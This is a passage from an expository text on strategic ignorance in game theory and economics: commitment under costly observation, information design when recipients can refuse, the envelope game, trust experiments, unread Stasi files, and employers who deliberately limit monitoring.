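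The small company in Taneva and Wiseman's procurement example faces a similar choice, because the report reveals which of two payoff tables applies, and not knowing makes the company safe to cooperate with. Kandel and colleagues conclude that participants recognised that forgoing information could lead the other player to cooperate more, and that their tendency to forgo it was consistent with rational play. The early rounds in Copenhagen suggest a weaker strategic understanding, since most second movers still chose to look.

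### When the refusal is hard to observe

First movers in Copenhagen learned of a visible refusal without effort or error. Outside a laboratory, checking whether someone has looked may take effort, and the evidence may be unreliable. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) argues that even slight unreliability can destroy the value of a commitment. In his model, a leader moves first and a follower sees the move imperfectly, and the slightest noise eliminates the leader's advantage.

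The procurement example shows why. The small company is the leader, and each company gets 2 if the small company openly refuses the report but only 1 if it openly reads it, because the large company then bids low. Suppose the large company receives a tip about whether the small company has read the report, and the tip is wrong 1% of the time. If the large company is certain that the small company has refused, it will treat any tip to the contrary as an error and bid high. But then the small company can read the report, invest and get 3 instead of 2. The small company therefore cannot refuse with certainty in equilibrium.

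Any cost of checking, however small, has the same effect. If the large company is certain of the refusal, it has no reason to pay to confirm it, and the small company can again read the report without consequence. The large company can foresee this, so if neither company randomises, the only equilibrium is the one in which the small company reads the report and each gets 1, as if the large company could not see a refusal.

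The argument depends on the follower being certain. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which players randomise, and that when the noise is small, its outcome is close to the one with perfect observation. Something similar happens in the procurement example when checking is costly. Suppose checking costs the large company 0.1, the small company refuses the report 90% of the time and otherwise reads it, and the large company checks half the time and bids high whenever it does not check.

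Neither company can then gain by changing its behaviour. The large company expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it bids high without checking. If it checks, it can respond correctly to what it finds, and it expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.1, which is also 1.8. The small company gets 2 from refusing. Reading the report brings it 1 if the large company checks and 3 if it does not, for an average of 2. In this equilibrium the refusal keeps nearly all its value because the small company occasionally reads the report. If it never did, the large company would stop checking.

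In some settings randomising does not help. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, including models of firms competing on quantity or price, a small cost of observing the leader gives both players exactly the payoffs they would get if the leader's move were unobservable. The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can pay to observe. According to *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, commitment loses all its value in a contest where the follower can pay to observe the leader's effort but not how effective that effort was.

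Real players have not behaved as Bagwell predicts. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) tested four versions of a game much like his, in which followers received signals of varying quality about the leader's move. The results for experienced players did not support the claim that the leader's advantage disappears. One explanation is that real people make mistakes and their opponents know it. A follower who thinks the leader might have slipped has a reason to pay attention to the signal, which gives the leader a reason to commit. *The Fragility of Commitment* gives this explanation theoretical support. Commitment regains its value when the paper replaces full rationality with models in which players choose better actions more often but sometimes err.

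A slightly unreliable or costly check therefore threatens strategic ignorance less than the theory first suggests. The threat is greater when the counterpart cannot check at all, as in the version with the hidden choice, where nearly everyone looked and the few who refused gained nothing.

### Counterparts who do not think about what others know

A refusal also fails if the counterpart sees it but does not draw the right conclusion. *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated* (Spurlino, 2026) gives reason to worry about this. In its experiment, a red player and a blue player decided whether to accept a deal that was equally likely to be red or blue. If both accepted, the player whose colour matched the deal got 90 points and the other got 10. If either rejected it, both got 30.

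When neither player knows the colour, both should accept, since a deal brings 50 points on average. If one player knows the colour, that player will accept only favourable deals. These are always bad for the other player, who should reject every deal, leaving both with 30 points. Being unable to tell the colours apart works like a commitment in this game, because a player who can't pick out the good deals is safe to trade with.

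Players could try to learn the colour by studying a grid of red and blue dots for up to 30 seconds and judging which colour was more common. In a practice stage, participants judged 84% of the easier grids correctly and 61% of the harder ones. Spurlino told players how difficult their own grid and their opponent's grid would be, and varied both difficulties over 120 rounds. A player facing someone with an easier grid should have been more reluctant to accept deals of either colour.

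A statistical analysis put 95 of the 100 participants in a group whose behaviour hardly changed with the opponent's grid. The other 5 became clearly more cautious against opponents with easy grids. But most participants responded strongly to the difficulty of their own grid, so they were not clicking at random.

They wrongly predicted what opponents would know. Players with easy grids were about 50 percentage points more likely to accept a favourable deal than an unfavourable one, but participants guessed that the gap was about 26 points. In a follow-up, Spurlino had people play against a computer that copied the average behaviour of the earlier participants, and he explained its strategy to them. These people did adjust, concentrating on avoiding bad deals when the computer was good at spotting them.

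The first movers in Copenhagen, however, did take the other player's knowledge into account. They asked for 50 when the other player refused to look and about 63 when the other player looked. If people generally failed to reason this way, strategic ignorance would rarely work, because a negotiator might give up useful information without changing the other side's behavior.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Poulsen and Roos told first movers whether the other player would see the demand, whereas Spurlino's participants knew only how hard it would be for an opponent to learn the colour, and had to infer whether the opponent would know it. The Copenhagen players saw the result of every round, while Spurlino's got no feedback until the end. The right response in the demand game was also an equal split, which many people would probably choose without any strategic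 reasoning. A negotiator who wants to benefit from not knowing would do well to state the refusal openly rather than leave the other side to infer it from how hard the information was to get.

### Giving information to people who may refuse it

Refusal is also a problem for anyone who provides information to influence what people do. The procurement agency, for example, wants its report to lead the large company to bid low and the small one to invest in the right solution. In standard theory, recipients read whatever they receive. Taneva and Wiseman instead assume that every recipient can publicly and irrevocably refuse, and work out how the provider should respond.

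They suggest US Forest Service timber auctions as a real case that broadly fits their model. A tract's value depends on its mix of tree species. The service can give bidders its own estimates and let them inspect selected areas, but a bidder may decline to inspect.

The provider must now also ensure that each recipient does at least as well by looking as by refusing, a requirement Taneva and Wiseman call a Look constraint. They find that it matters in two standard applications, speculative attacks on a currency and a game in which two players decide whether to invest. In both, if the provider offers the information that would be best if everyone had to look, there is no equilibrium in which everyone chooses to look.

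One remedy is to make looking more rewarding. The agency could replace its public report with truthful private messages, sent at random in the following proportions. The large company knows the proportions but not what the small company has received, unless its own message reveals it.

| Frequency | Message to the small company | Message to the large company | Result | Payoffs (small, large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
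| 35% | The right solution | The small company knows the solution | Investment, low bid | 1, 1 |
| 40% | The right solution | Nothing | Investment, high bid | 3, 0 |
| 25% | Nothing | Nothing | No investment, high bid | 2, 2 |

When the large company learns nothing, the small company may or may not have invested. The large company then averages 0.77 from a high bid and 0.62 from a low one, so it bids high. The small company gets 2.05 on average from looking at its messages, slightly more than the 2 it would get by refusing. The large company also does better by looking, averaging 0.85 instead of 0.75. The agency gets the outcome it wants 35% of the time. With the full public report, the agency would never get that outcome, because the small company would refuse to read it.

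The other remedy is to make refusing less rewarding by giving the other recipients information that helps them punish anyone who refuses. This would not work on the small company, because the large company's best response to an uninformed rival is the high bid that the rival wants. Even where it can work, the other recipients still have the extra information when nobody refuses, and it may stop them from doing what the provider wants.

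Taneva and Wiseman show that trying to avoid this by sending the extra information only after someone has refused can leave the provider worse off, because recipients then need a separate reason to look at each message. Letting recipients talk to each other can help. Suppose one player needs certain information to act as the provider wishes, but is willing to punish the other player's refusal to look only if they don't have that information. The provider can send it to the other player to pass on. If the other player refuses to look, the information never arrives, and the first player remains willing to punish.

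The option to refuse information can hurt the recipients, even when the provider wants only to maximise their payoffs. Each recipient may be tempted to refuse for their own advantage, and the provider then has to distort the information to keep them all willing to look at it. Taneva and Wiseman prove that in some games every recipient ends up worse off than if none could refuse.

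## Cooperating without checking the cost or the partner

In the demand game, refusing to look leads a rival to ask for less. It can also reassure someone deciding whether to deal with the person at all. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of asking a colleague to proofread a paper. A colleague who agrees at once makes a better impression than one who first asks how many pages it has, even if both end up reading it. The question is sensible and easy to ask, but it suggests that the colleague would have refused a longer paper.

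### The envelope game

Hoffman and colleagues model this with the envelope game. At the start of each round, one player, the helper, receives a sealed envelope containing the amount they would get by defecting in that round, which is usually small but occasionally large. The helper can open the envelope at no cost, and then cooperates or defects. The partner sees both choices and either ends the relationship or continues it. If the partner continues it, another round follows with probability w.

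Cooperating gives the helper a payoff of a in that round and benefits the partner. Defecting harms the partner and gives the helper S if the temptation is small or L if it is large, both more than a. The の chance of a large temptation is h. The harm is serious enough that the partner would rather have no relationship than one with a helper who defects whenever the temptation is large.

The game has three main equilibria.

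| Helper | Partner | When this is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Always ends the relationship | Always |
| Cooperates without looking | Ends the relationship if the helper looks | a/(1 − w) ≥ (1 − h)S + hL |
| Looks and cooperates anyway | Ends the relationship if the helper defects | a/(1 − w) ≥ L |

The left-hand side of both conditions is the helper's expected payoff from a relationship that ends only by chance. For example, if a is 1 and w is 0.9, the relationship lasts ten rounds on average and is worth 10. Suppose the small temptation is 2, the large one is 15, and the large one comes up 20% of the time. With these numbers, cooperation can last only if the helper doesn't open the envelope. A helper who finds 15 will take it, because staying is worth only 10. Without looking, the helper has to compare 10 with the average temptation of 4.6, and so cooperates every time.

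If the large temptation were 9 instead of 15, the helper would cooperate even after seeing it, so the partner would have no reason to mind the helper looking. Hoffman and colleagues argue that a business partner who calculates carefully is no threat if they would always gain less from cheating than from the partnership.

The partner's reason for ending a relationship because the helper looked is less obvious. Opening the envelope doesn't harm the partner, and a partner who is sure that the helper never looks has no more reason to watch for it than the large company had in the procurement example. Hoffman and colleagues answer that even a small chance of the helper looking gives the partner enough reason to watch.

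People don't have to work this out for themselves. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread, as they would through imitation or trial and error. They started from 10,000 random mixes of strategies for each of 50 values of a, and the populations settled into outcomes that matched the three equilibria. Cooperation without looking was stable only if enough partners were ready to leave when the other person looked. People who learn this way might simply feel that looking is wrong.

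Hoffman and colleagues use the model to explain why suggesting a prenuptial agreement can damage a relationship, and why people condemn anyone who even considers selling a child, even if that person decides against it. These explanations are plausible but hard to assess, because there are other reasons to dislike both behaviors. The model also predicts that such taboos should appear where temptations are large but rare and giving in does serious harm. This prediction is testable, but Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown it to be true.

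### A single encounter

*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) points out an awkward feature of the repeated game. In the equilibrium where the helper cooperates without looking, the partner leaves if the helper looks, because the helper would then defect in every later round, however small the temptation. A real person who looked would probably still cooperate when the temptation was small. Repeated games also tend to have many equilibria, which makes it hard to predict what players will do.

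Hilbe and colleagues avoid both problems with a version played only once. The helper decides whether to open the envelope, the partner sees that choice and decides whether to stay or leave, and then the helper cooperates or defects. Christian Hilbe and Laura Schmid give a numerical example in a chapter of Hertwig and Engel's *Deliberate Ignorance*. If the partner leaves, both players get 0. If the partner stays and the helper cooperates, each gets 6, but the helper also pays a cost of either 7 or 1. If the helper defects, the helper gets 1 and the partner gets −12.

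Cooperating therefore gives the helper 5 when the cost is low and −1 when it is high, while defecting gives 1. A helper who has checked the cost will cooperate only when it is low. If h is now the chance of a high cost, the partner can expect 6(1 − h) − 12h from such a helper, which is positive only if h is below 1/3.

A helper who has not looked must treat both cases alike. Cooperating yields 4 more than defecting when the cost is low and 2 less when it is high, so the helper cooperates if 4(1 − h) ≥ 2h, or h ≤ 2/3. The table shows each player's expected payoff if the partner stays, with the helper's first.

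| Chance of a high cost | Helper looks | Helper does not look | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.2, 2.4 | 3.8, 6 | The helper looks and the partner stays |
| 0.5 | 3, −3 | 2, 6 | The helper does not look and the partner stays |
| 0.8 | 1.8, −8.4 | 1, −12 | The partner leaves in either case |

When the chance is 1/2, a helper who has looked gets 0 because the partner leaves, while one who hasn't looked keeps the partner and gets 2. When the chance is 0.2, the partner would still prefer the helper not to look but can't credibly threaten to leave, because even a helper who has looked is worth 2.4 to the partner. When it is 0.8, not looking doesn't help, since a helper who hasn't looked would defect every time.

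The helper therefore chooses ignorance when the chance of a high cost is between 1/3 and 2/3. This means the partner can benefit when high costs become more common. If the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the partner no longer tolerates looking at the cost, so the helper stops looking and cooperates every time instead of 70% of the time. The partner's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 6, while the helper's falls from 3.8 to 2.6.

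Hilbe and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with slightly different payoffs, in which 100 helpers and 100 partners tended to copy whoever was doing well. When temptation was high 20% of the time, helpers looked, and about 80% of encounters ended in cooperation. When temptation was high 60% of the time, helpers quickly learned to cooperate without looking. When it was high 90% of the time, most partners left.

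The range in which ignorance works also depends on how much a defection harms the partner. Only the harm in high-cost cases affects the lower limit, because a helper who has looked defects only in those cases. If the partner would lose 30 instead of 12 in a high-cost case, the lower limit would fall from 1/3 to 1/6. Hilbe and colleagues conclude that cooperation without looking is most likely when the helper is most tempted to defect in the cases where the partner has most to lose.

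This commitment is weaker than the kind that the economist Robert Frank attributed to emotions such as love. In Frank's account, as Hilbe and colleagues describe it, emotions bind people to act in ways that might never benefit them. His critics reply that evolution should favour people who show the emotion and then defect. A helper who declines to look gives up only the option to be selective, and cooperates because doing so benefits the helper on average. The arrangement depends on the helper being unable to look in secret, because looking would raise the helper's payoff from 2 to 3 at a chance of 1/2.

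### When it is better to look and be honest

The helper might instead open the envelope and tell the partner what it contains. With Hilbe and Schmid's numbers, the partner should not believe a helper who reports a low cost. A helper who finds a high cost would also report a low one, because the helper then gets 1 if the partner stays and 0 if the partner leaves.

But suppose a guilty conscience or a fine reduces the helper's payoff from defecting to −0.5. A helper who finds a high cost would then rather withdraw, for a payoff of 0, than defect for −0.5 or cooperate for −1. The helper has no reason to lie, so the partner can trust the report. If high and low costs are equally likely, a helper who looks gets 5 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 2.5, compared with 2 for not looking.

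Looking at the cost and reporting it honestly therefore beats ignorance when the helper would rather withdraw than defect. A friend who would rather refuse to help with a house move than agree and not turn up can safely ask how many flights of stairs there are. The person moving may still wish the friend hadn't asked. In the numerical example, the partner's average payoff falls from 6 to 3 because the helper withdraws half the time. The partner can't prevent this by threatening to leave a helper who looks, because a helper who reports a low cost is still worth 6 to them.

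### Ignorance as a signal

So far, the partner has known how often the helper faces high costs, and not looking has worked by changing what the helper will do. If the partner doesn't know how often costs are high, the helper's willingness not to look may also be a sign of reliability, because someone who rarely faces high costs loses little by not checking.

Suppose that reliable people face a high cost 10% of the time and busy people 60% of the time. Someone at work asks a newcomer, who could be either, for a favour. As before, helping yields 5 if the cost is low and −1 if it is high, and refusing yields 1. Checking the cost first lets the newcomer refuse high-cost favours, which saves 2 each time, so checking is worth 0.2 on average to a reliable person and 1.2 to a busy one.

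A potential partner sees only whether the newcomer checks. The two may later deal with each other, with the same payoffs, but this time the partner can't see whether the newcomer checks. Both kinds of newcomer, reliable and busy, will then check. The partner would gain 4.2 on average from dealing with a reliable newcomer and lose 4.8 with a busy one. A reliable newcomer would gain 4.6 from the deal and a busy one 2.6.

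What happens depends on how many newcomers are reliable and how likely the later deal is.

| Share of reliable newcomers | Chance of a later deal | Who declines to check | Whom the partner accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 53% | Any | Nobody | Everyone |
| Below 53% | Below 4% | Nobody | Nobody |
| Below 53% | 4% to 46% | Reliable people | Those who did not check |
| Below 53% | Above 46% | Reliable people and some busy ones | Some of those who did not check |

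If most newcomers are reliable, the partner can accept everyone and nobody needs to prove anything. If most are busy, the outcome depends on the chance of a later deal. Below 4%, even reliable people won't give up the information. Between 4% and 46%, the deal is likely enough for a reliable person to give up 0.2 but not for a busy person to give up 1.2, so the partner can tell them apart perfectly. Above 46%, busy people copy the reliable ones some of the time. They would always do so if it always worked, but the partner knows that some non-checkers are busy and doesn't accept all of them.

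Other equilibria can exist when most newcomers are reliable. If the later deal is likely enough, everyone may decline to check because the partner would take checking as a sign of being busy. Not checking then reveals nothing about anyone, because everyone does it.

Not looking works as a commitment even when looking was impossible, but it works as a signal only when the person could have looked. A helper whose envelope is glued shut can't pick and choose, so the partner is as safe as with a helper who declined to open it. A newcomer who had no way to ask about the cost reveals nothing by not asking. The commitment protects the partner by keeping the helper from looking, whereas a reliable newcomer who declined to check the first favour can still look in the later deal. The partner is safe then only because reliable people seldom find a reason to defect.

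### Do people trust those who don't look?

Hoffman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people read about someone who returned a lost wallet. Readers thought better of someone who returned it without hesitating than of someone who hesitated first. This suggests that people notice how others reach a decision as well as what they decide, although the readers had nothing at stake in judging a character in a story.

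*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which participants decided whether to help someone at a cost to themselves, and another participant then decided whether to trust them with money. People were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they had made the decision. Those who helped without calculating proved more trustworthy than those who calculated first, and others trusted them more.

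The effect of being observed is the most important of these results, because if people declined to calculate only to save time and effort, it should not matter who is watching. The greater trustworthiness of uncalculating helpers supports the signalling account in particular, because they showed it in a separate decision that their earlier ignorance did not constrain.

Capraro and Kuilder (2015) got a much less favourable result in *To know or not to know?*, which studied altruism instead of trustworthiness. They recruited 1,088 people online and randomly assigned them to seven groups. In three groups, each person chose between a fair option, which gave them and a stranger 20 cents each, and a selfish one, which gave them 30 cents and the stranger 10. Everyone knew which option was fair and which was selfish. One group also saw the exact amounts, one could not see them, and one could choose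 whether to see them. People in the other four groups guessed what the choosers had done and earned 20 cents if they were right.

Observers expected 73.8% of the people who chose to see the amounts to pick the selfish option, but only 50.9% did. About 57% of those who saw the amounts automatically made the selfish choice, so the people who chose to look were no more selfish. Observers' guesses were badly wrong only for people who had chosen to look, and were fairly accurate for those shown the amounts automatically.

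Capraro and Kuilder published a revised version in 2016 with a second experiment, which measured altruism by how much people gave away in a dictator game, where one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. As before, people who looked were about as altruistic as people who did not, but observers thought they were less altruistic.

These results show that people can infer too much from someone's decision to look, but they are only weak evidence against the envelope game. In that game, a helper avoids looking because the partner might leave, whereas here the stranger had no say and nobody needed the chooser's trust afterwards. Looking carried no penalty, and about 90% of people did it. The signalling example similarly predicts that when there is no later deal, everyone checks and checking reveals nothing. The information was also less useful than the contents of the envelope,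 because people already knew that the selfish option would pay them more and could learn only how much more.

As a group, the people who looked could not have been much more selfish than average, because nine people in ten looked. An observer who knew this would have made nearly the same guess about them as about people in general. Observers may have assumed that far more people would decline to look, or they may have carried over a suspicion that makes sense in everyday life, where people who check the cost of a favour often do back out.

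If people are generally this suspicious, a person who needs someone's trust has more reason to avoid looking than the theory implies, even if looking would not change their behavior. But about 90% of the people in this experiment would have drawn unfair suspicion for a harmless choice.

### Not checking the partner

Someone may also decline to check the other person's record. In *The Cost of Appearing Suspicious?* (2018), Ili Ma, Alan Sanfey and Wei Ji Ma studied this with the trust game, in which an investor can give money to a trustee, the money grows, and the trustee decides how much to return. Investors could first check the trustee's past behavior. Trustees were more willing to repay investors who had not checked.

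The envelope game does not directly explain this. By the time the trustee decides, the investor has handed over the money, so a trustee who cared only about money would keep all of it whether or not the investor had checked. The trustees were apparently rewarding trust or punishing suspicion.

An investor who expects this must weigh the protection a check provides against the offence it may cause. Suppose the investor gains 5 if the trustee repays and loses 10 otherwise, and 80% of trustees would repay an investor who had not checked. Investing without checking brings 2 on average. If a check identified the other 20% perfectly and offended nobody, the investor could avoid those trustees and average 4. But if the check led more than one in six of the trustworthy trustees to keep the money, the investor would do better not to check. So checking can still be worthwhile when it causes some offence,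 especially if untrustworthy partners are common or the possible loss is large.

People can also choose not to check on those they have known for years. The Stasi, the East German secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 200,000 unofficial informants by 1989. A law passed at the end of 1991 gave people the right to read their own files, which could reveal that a friend, colleague or relative had informed on them. Hertwig and Ellerbrock (2022), in *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation*, report that about 2.17 million people had applied to read theirs by the end of 2020.

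Many people who suspect that the Stasi kept a file on them have not applied to see it. In a representative survey of 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany and were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell, 973 thought they might have a file, but only 277 of those (28%) had applied to see it. Hertwig and Ellerbrock estimate from this survey that there would have been about 5.25 million applications if everyone who suspected they had a file had applied.

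Hertwig and Ellerbrock gave 134 people who had decided not to read their Stasi files a questionnaire listing 15 possible reasons, and interviewed another 22 about their lives. Loh Down on Science's *Blissfully Ignorant* reports that the most common reason was that the file no longer seemed relevant. Some people feared finding out that someone close to them had been an informant. Others did not trust what the Stasi had written, or rejected the new political system's authority to control access to the files. Some had to keep working with colleagues who might have collaborated.

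As with the Huntington's test, only some of these reasons amount to strategic ignorance. The clearest case is someone who leaves the file unread to keep working with a colleague or stay close to a brother, because they would treat the other person differently after reading it. Hertwig and Ellerbrock conclude that the people they studied seemed to put cooperation and harmony ahead of justice.

The survey's participants were volunteers, many recruited through newspaper and radio appeals, so they may have had stronger or clearer reasons than most people who never applied. Many were also explaining a decision they had first made decades earlier. The survey shows that not applying was common, but it can't show how often the wish to preserve a relationship was the deciding reason.

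Where this ignorance was strategic, it worked differently from a refusal in the envelope game. A former informant usually could not know whether a colleague had read the file, so the refusal could not reassure them in advance. Instead, it let the person who refused go on treating colleagues as before, much as the non-smoker in Carrillo and Mariotti's example avoids a fact that would change their later behaviour. The files also stayed open, so anyone who left theirs unread in 1992 could change their mind after a quarrel, a retirement or a death in the family.

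## Employers and trading partners who choose not to monitor

Someone who leaves a Stasi file unread avoids becoming harsher towards a colleague, whereas an employer may refuse information that would make them too lenient. A manager can also gain by not seeing alternatives they would be tempted to impose, and a trading partner by not seeing investments they would be tempted to exploit. Employers, managers and trading partners do this to get the other party to work harder or invest more.

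### Not learning why output was low

*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that making it cheaper for an employer to learn whether a bad year was the worker's fault can hurt the employer, because cheaper information can make the employer's threats harder to commit to.

Suppose an employer hires a worker for a year and then either keeps or replaces them for a second year. Of every 100 workers, 60 are capable and know it, and the other 40 always fail. A capable worker has an 80% chance of success in a year of hard work and a 30% chance otherwise. A success is worth 100 to the employer. A worker values keeping the job at 10 and avoiding a year of hard work at 3. Nobody works hard in the second year, because there is no later job to protect.

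An employer who sees only results dismisses everyone who fails. When capable workers try hard, 12 of them fail through bad luck, along with the 40 workers who always fail, so a worker who has failed has only a 23% chance of being capable, compared with 60% for a replacement. Capable workers do try hard, because hard work raises their chance of keeping the job by 50 percentage points. That increase is worth 5 to them, which outweighs the 3 they lose through the effort.

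Now suppose the employer learns the cause of every failure. The employer will keep a capable worker whether the failure came from bad luck or idleness, because even a capable worker who was idle is a better prospect for next year than an average replacement. Capable workers' jobs are then safe whatever they do, so they stop trying.

| What the employer learns | Expected value in year 1 | Expected value in year 2 | Total |
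|---|---|---|---|
| Only the result | 48 | 23.8 | 71.8 |
| The result and its cause | 18 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

The employer loses 1.4 in the second year by not investigating, because it dismisses the 12 capable workers who were unlucky and replaces them with average ones. Each of the 12 also loses a job worth 10. In this example, a capable worker is worth only 12 more than a replacement in the second year. If the difference were more than 250, perhaps because good workers stay for decades, the employer would do better to investigate. Investigating is also better if effort makes little difference to output.

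The threat of dismissal makes capable workers try hard only if investigating failures is expensive enough. When they do try hard, finding out the cause of a failure is worth 2.8 to the employer, because it offers a 23% chance of keeping someone worth 12 more than a replacement. If an investigation costs less than that, the employer will always investigate, and capable workers will foresee this and stop trying. If it costs more than 6.1, the employer will never investigate. Between these figures, the outcome depends on what each side expects. If capable workers try hard, they cause few of the failures, so investigating isn't worthwhile. If they don't, they cause more of the failures, so the employer investigates and they have no need to try.

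A new reporting system that made failures easy to investigate could therefore reduce output, even though it would make sense to use it each time. The employer might prevent this by buying the work from an outside contractor and judging the contractor only on what is delivered. A manager who asks not to be told why a deadline was missed is trying to do the same without changing the organisation, but has to resist asking later.

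Keeping one's distance can improve more than effort. Crémer (2010), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, shows that cutting the flow of information between an employer and a worker can strengthen the worker's incentive to reveal what they privately know.

### Reading only part of the record

An employer can also look at only part of a worker's record. Cowen and Glazer (1996) argue in *More monitoring can induce less effort* that this can reduce shirking if pay falls sharply once observed shirking passes a critical level.

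For example, suppose a worker faces a penalty of 150 if the employer finds them idle on more than 20% of the days it checks. The job lasts 100 days, and each idle day is worth 1 to the worker. If the employer checks every day, the worker can be idle on 20 days without penalty. If the employer checks only four days, chosen at random, one idle day among the four is 25%, which triggers the penalty. A worker who is idle for one day then gains 1 but has a 4% chance of being penalized, an expected loss of 6. Being idle more often doesn't help, since even 100 idle days are worth less than the penalty, so the worker is never idle.

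Checking fewer days helps here because the worker can no longer aim precisely for the threshold. This advantage would disappear if the penalty rose steadily with each idle day.

Light scrutiny can also encourage effort when workers compete for a prize. Dubey and Wu's *Competitive Prizes* (2001) considers an employer who promotes whichever worker produced more in a random sample of periods. They showed that the best sample for the employer is small, and becomes a negligible share of the record as the number of periods grows.

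Suppose two workers of unequal ability compete for a promotion worth 100, and a year of hard work costs each of them 10. The table shows the weaker worker's chance of producing more than the stronger one in a given week.

| | Stronger worker tries hard | Stronger worker coasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker worker tries hard | 20% | 35% |
| Weaker worker coasts | 5% | 20% |

If the employer compares 51 weeks and promotes whoever did better in most of them, the weaker worker has only about a 1% chance of promotion, even by trying hard against a rival who doesn't. That chance is too small to justify the effort, so the weaker worker gives up, and the stronger one is almost certain to be promoted without trying hard. If the employer instead judges by one week chosen at random after the year ends, trying hard raises either worker's chance of promotion by 15 percentage points, whatever the other does,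 so both try hard.

The drawback is that the employer promotes the weaker worker 20% of the time. The employer should read the whole record if choosing the right person matters more than the year's output, or if the two workers are equally able. When they are equally able, trying hard against a rival who coasts would raise a worker's chance of promotion from 50% to about 99% under full scrutiny, but only to 65% under light scrutiny.

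In an experiment, Kareev and Avrahami (2007) found that minimal scrutiny could lead to better performance than full scrutiny, but only when the weaker competitor could realistically close the gap. A worker with no chance of winning even a single week has no reason to try at either level of scrutiny.

Light scrutiny also requires the employer to commit to it in advance. Once the year is over, workers have already put in their effort, and the employer would make a better decision by reading everything. Workers who expect this will behave as they would under full scrutiny, so the employer needs a rule that is hard to abandon at the end of the year.

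### Leaving the choice to a subordinate

A manager may want a subordinate to look for good ideas as well as work hard at a known task. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who knows little about the options keeps the right to decide but usually approves whatever a well-informed subordinate recommends. The prospect of gaining real authority in this way gives the subordinate a reason to become well informed.

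In one model, a manager and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects, some so bad that neither would choose a project without information. An informed manager picks their own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, the manager approves the subordinate's favourite. If neither is informed, they choose no project.

Suppose the manager's favourite is worth 100 to the manager, while the subordinate's favourite is worth 80 to the manager and 100 to the subordinate. Let E be the manager's chance of becoming informed and e the subordinate's, and suppose that reaching e costs the subordinate 50e². The subordinate's own research matters only if the manager remains uninformed, so the subordinate chooses e to maximise

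(1 − E) × 100e − 50e²

The best choice is e = 1 − E. The more likely the manager is to become informed, the less the subordinate tries. Before subtracting the cost of the manager's own research, the manager's expected payoff is

100E + 80(1 − E)e

| Manager's chance of becoming informed | Subordinate's chance of becoming informed | Manager's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80 |
| 25% | 75% | 70 |
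| 50% | 50% | 70 |
| 75% | 25% | 80 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 |

A manager who investigates half-heartedly does worse than one who doesn't investigate at all. Investigating leaves the manager better off only if the chance of finding the answer is above 75%, and that chance would have to be even higher after accounting for the manager's own time. Aghion and Tirole therefore predict that managers will keep control of activities they already know well from experience.

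The manager has to avoid learning about the alternatives to the subordinate's proposal. Promising not to look is unlikely to be enough, because a manager who expects a good proposal can still raise their payoff from 80 to 100 by learning the alternatives and overruling it. Aghion and Tirole suggest that overload can solve this problem, because a manager with many subordinates has little time to investigate each one's projects. They argue that, in a sense, the best organisations are always overloaded. Urgent deadlines have a similar effect. A manager may also develop a reputation for intervening only in important matters.

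The manager could instead encourage initiative by giving the subordinate the formal right to decide, but within a firm the manager can often take that right back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy have described subordinates' decision rights as loaned, not owned. Where that is true, the manager may be able to delegate convincingly only by staying uninformed.

Subordinates sometimes have reasons to keep a manager uninformed. Suppose a subordinate has a 75% chance of finding a good project and would get only half as much from the manager's favourite project as from their own favourite. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this subordinate would withhold anything that made the manager's investigation easier. A subordinate with the formal right to decide would not have to worry about being overruled, since the manager could only advise. A manager who keeps the right to decide may therefore hear less from subordinates.

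Employers still have reason to audit expenses. Aghion and Tirole point out that in cases such as embezzlement and tax evasion, both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, and more checking makes people behave better. Checking discourages effort in their model because the subordinate is searching for a project and loses the reward for finding it if the manager rejects it.

Dominguez-Martinez, Sloof and von Siemens (2014), in *Monitored by your friends, not your foes*, tested this idea in a laboratory experiment. Their 2010 working paper, *Monitoring your Friends, not your Foes*, gives the details. In the experiment, 170 students in Amsterdam played as managers or workers and changed partners between rounds. Each round had three projects, and neither player initially knew which was which. The manager first decided whether to pay 10 points to monitor. The worker saw this decision and could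 then pay 10 points to learn what each project was worth. After the worker recommended a project, the manager chose one.

A manager who monitored learned everything the worker learned. In the main part of the experiment, a manager who did not monitor saw only the payoffs of the recommended project. If the worker learned nothing, the manager had to choose blindly, and the two earned an average of 65 points each.

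The researchers varied how closely the two players' interests matched. When their interests were far apart, the manager's favourite project gave the manager 100 and the worker 15, while the worker's favourite gave the manager 80 and the worker 100. A monitored worker who paid for information could expect the manager to choose the manager's favourite, leaving the worker with only 5 after the payment. A blind choice would give the worker 65, so the worker should not pay for the information. The manager could expect 80 without monitoring and 55 with it.

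When interests were close, the manager's favourite still gave the worker 80, so even a monitored worker should gather information. The manager could then get 90 after paying to monitor, compared with 80 without monitoring. When interests were identical, monitoring wasted 10 points. The theory therefore predicts monitoring only when interests are close but not identical.

| Players' interests | Rounds in which managers monitored | Workers who gathered information when not monitored | Workers who gathered information when monitored |
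|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 29% | 89% | 99% |
| Close | 75% | 77% | 60% |
| Far apart | 19% | 77% | 17% |

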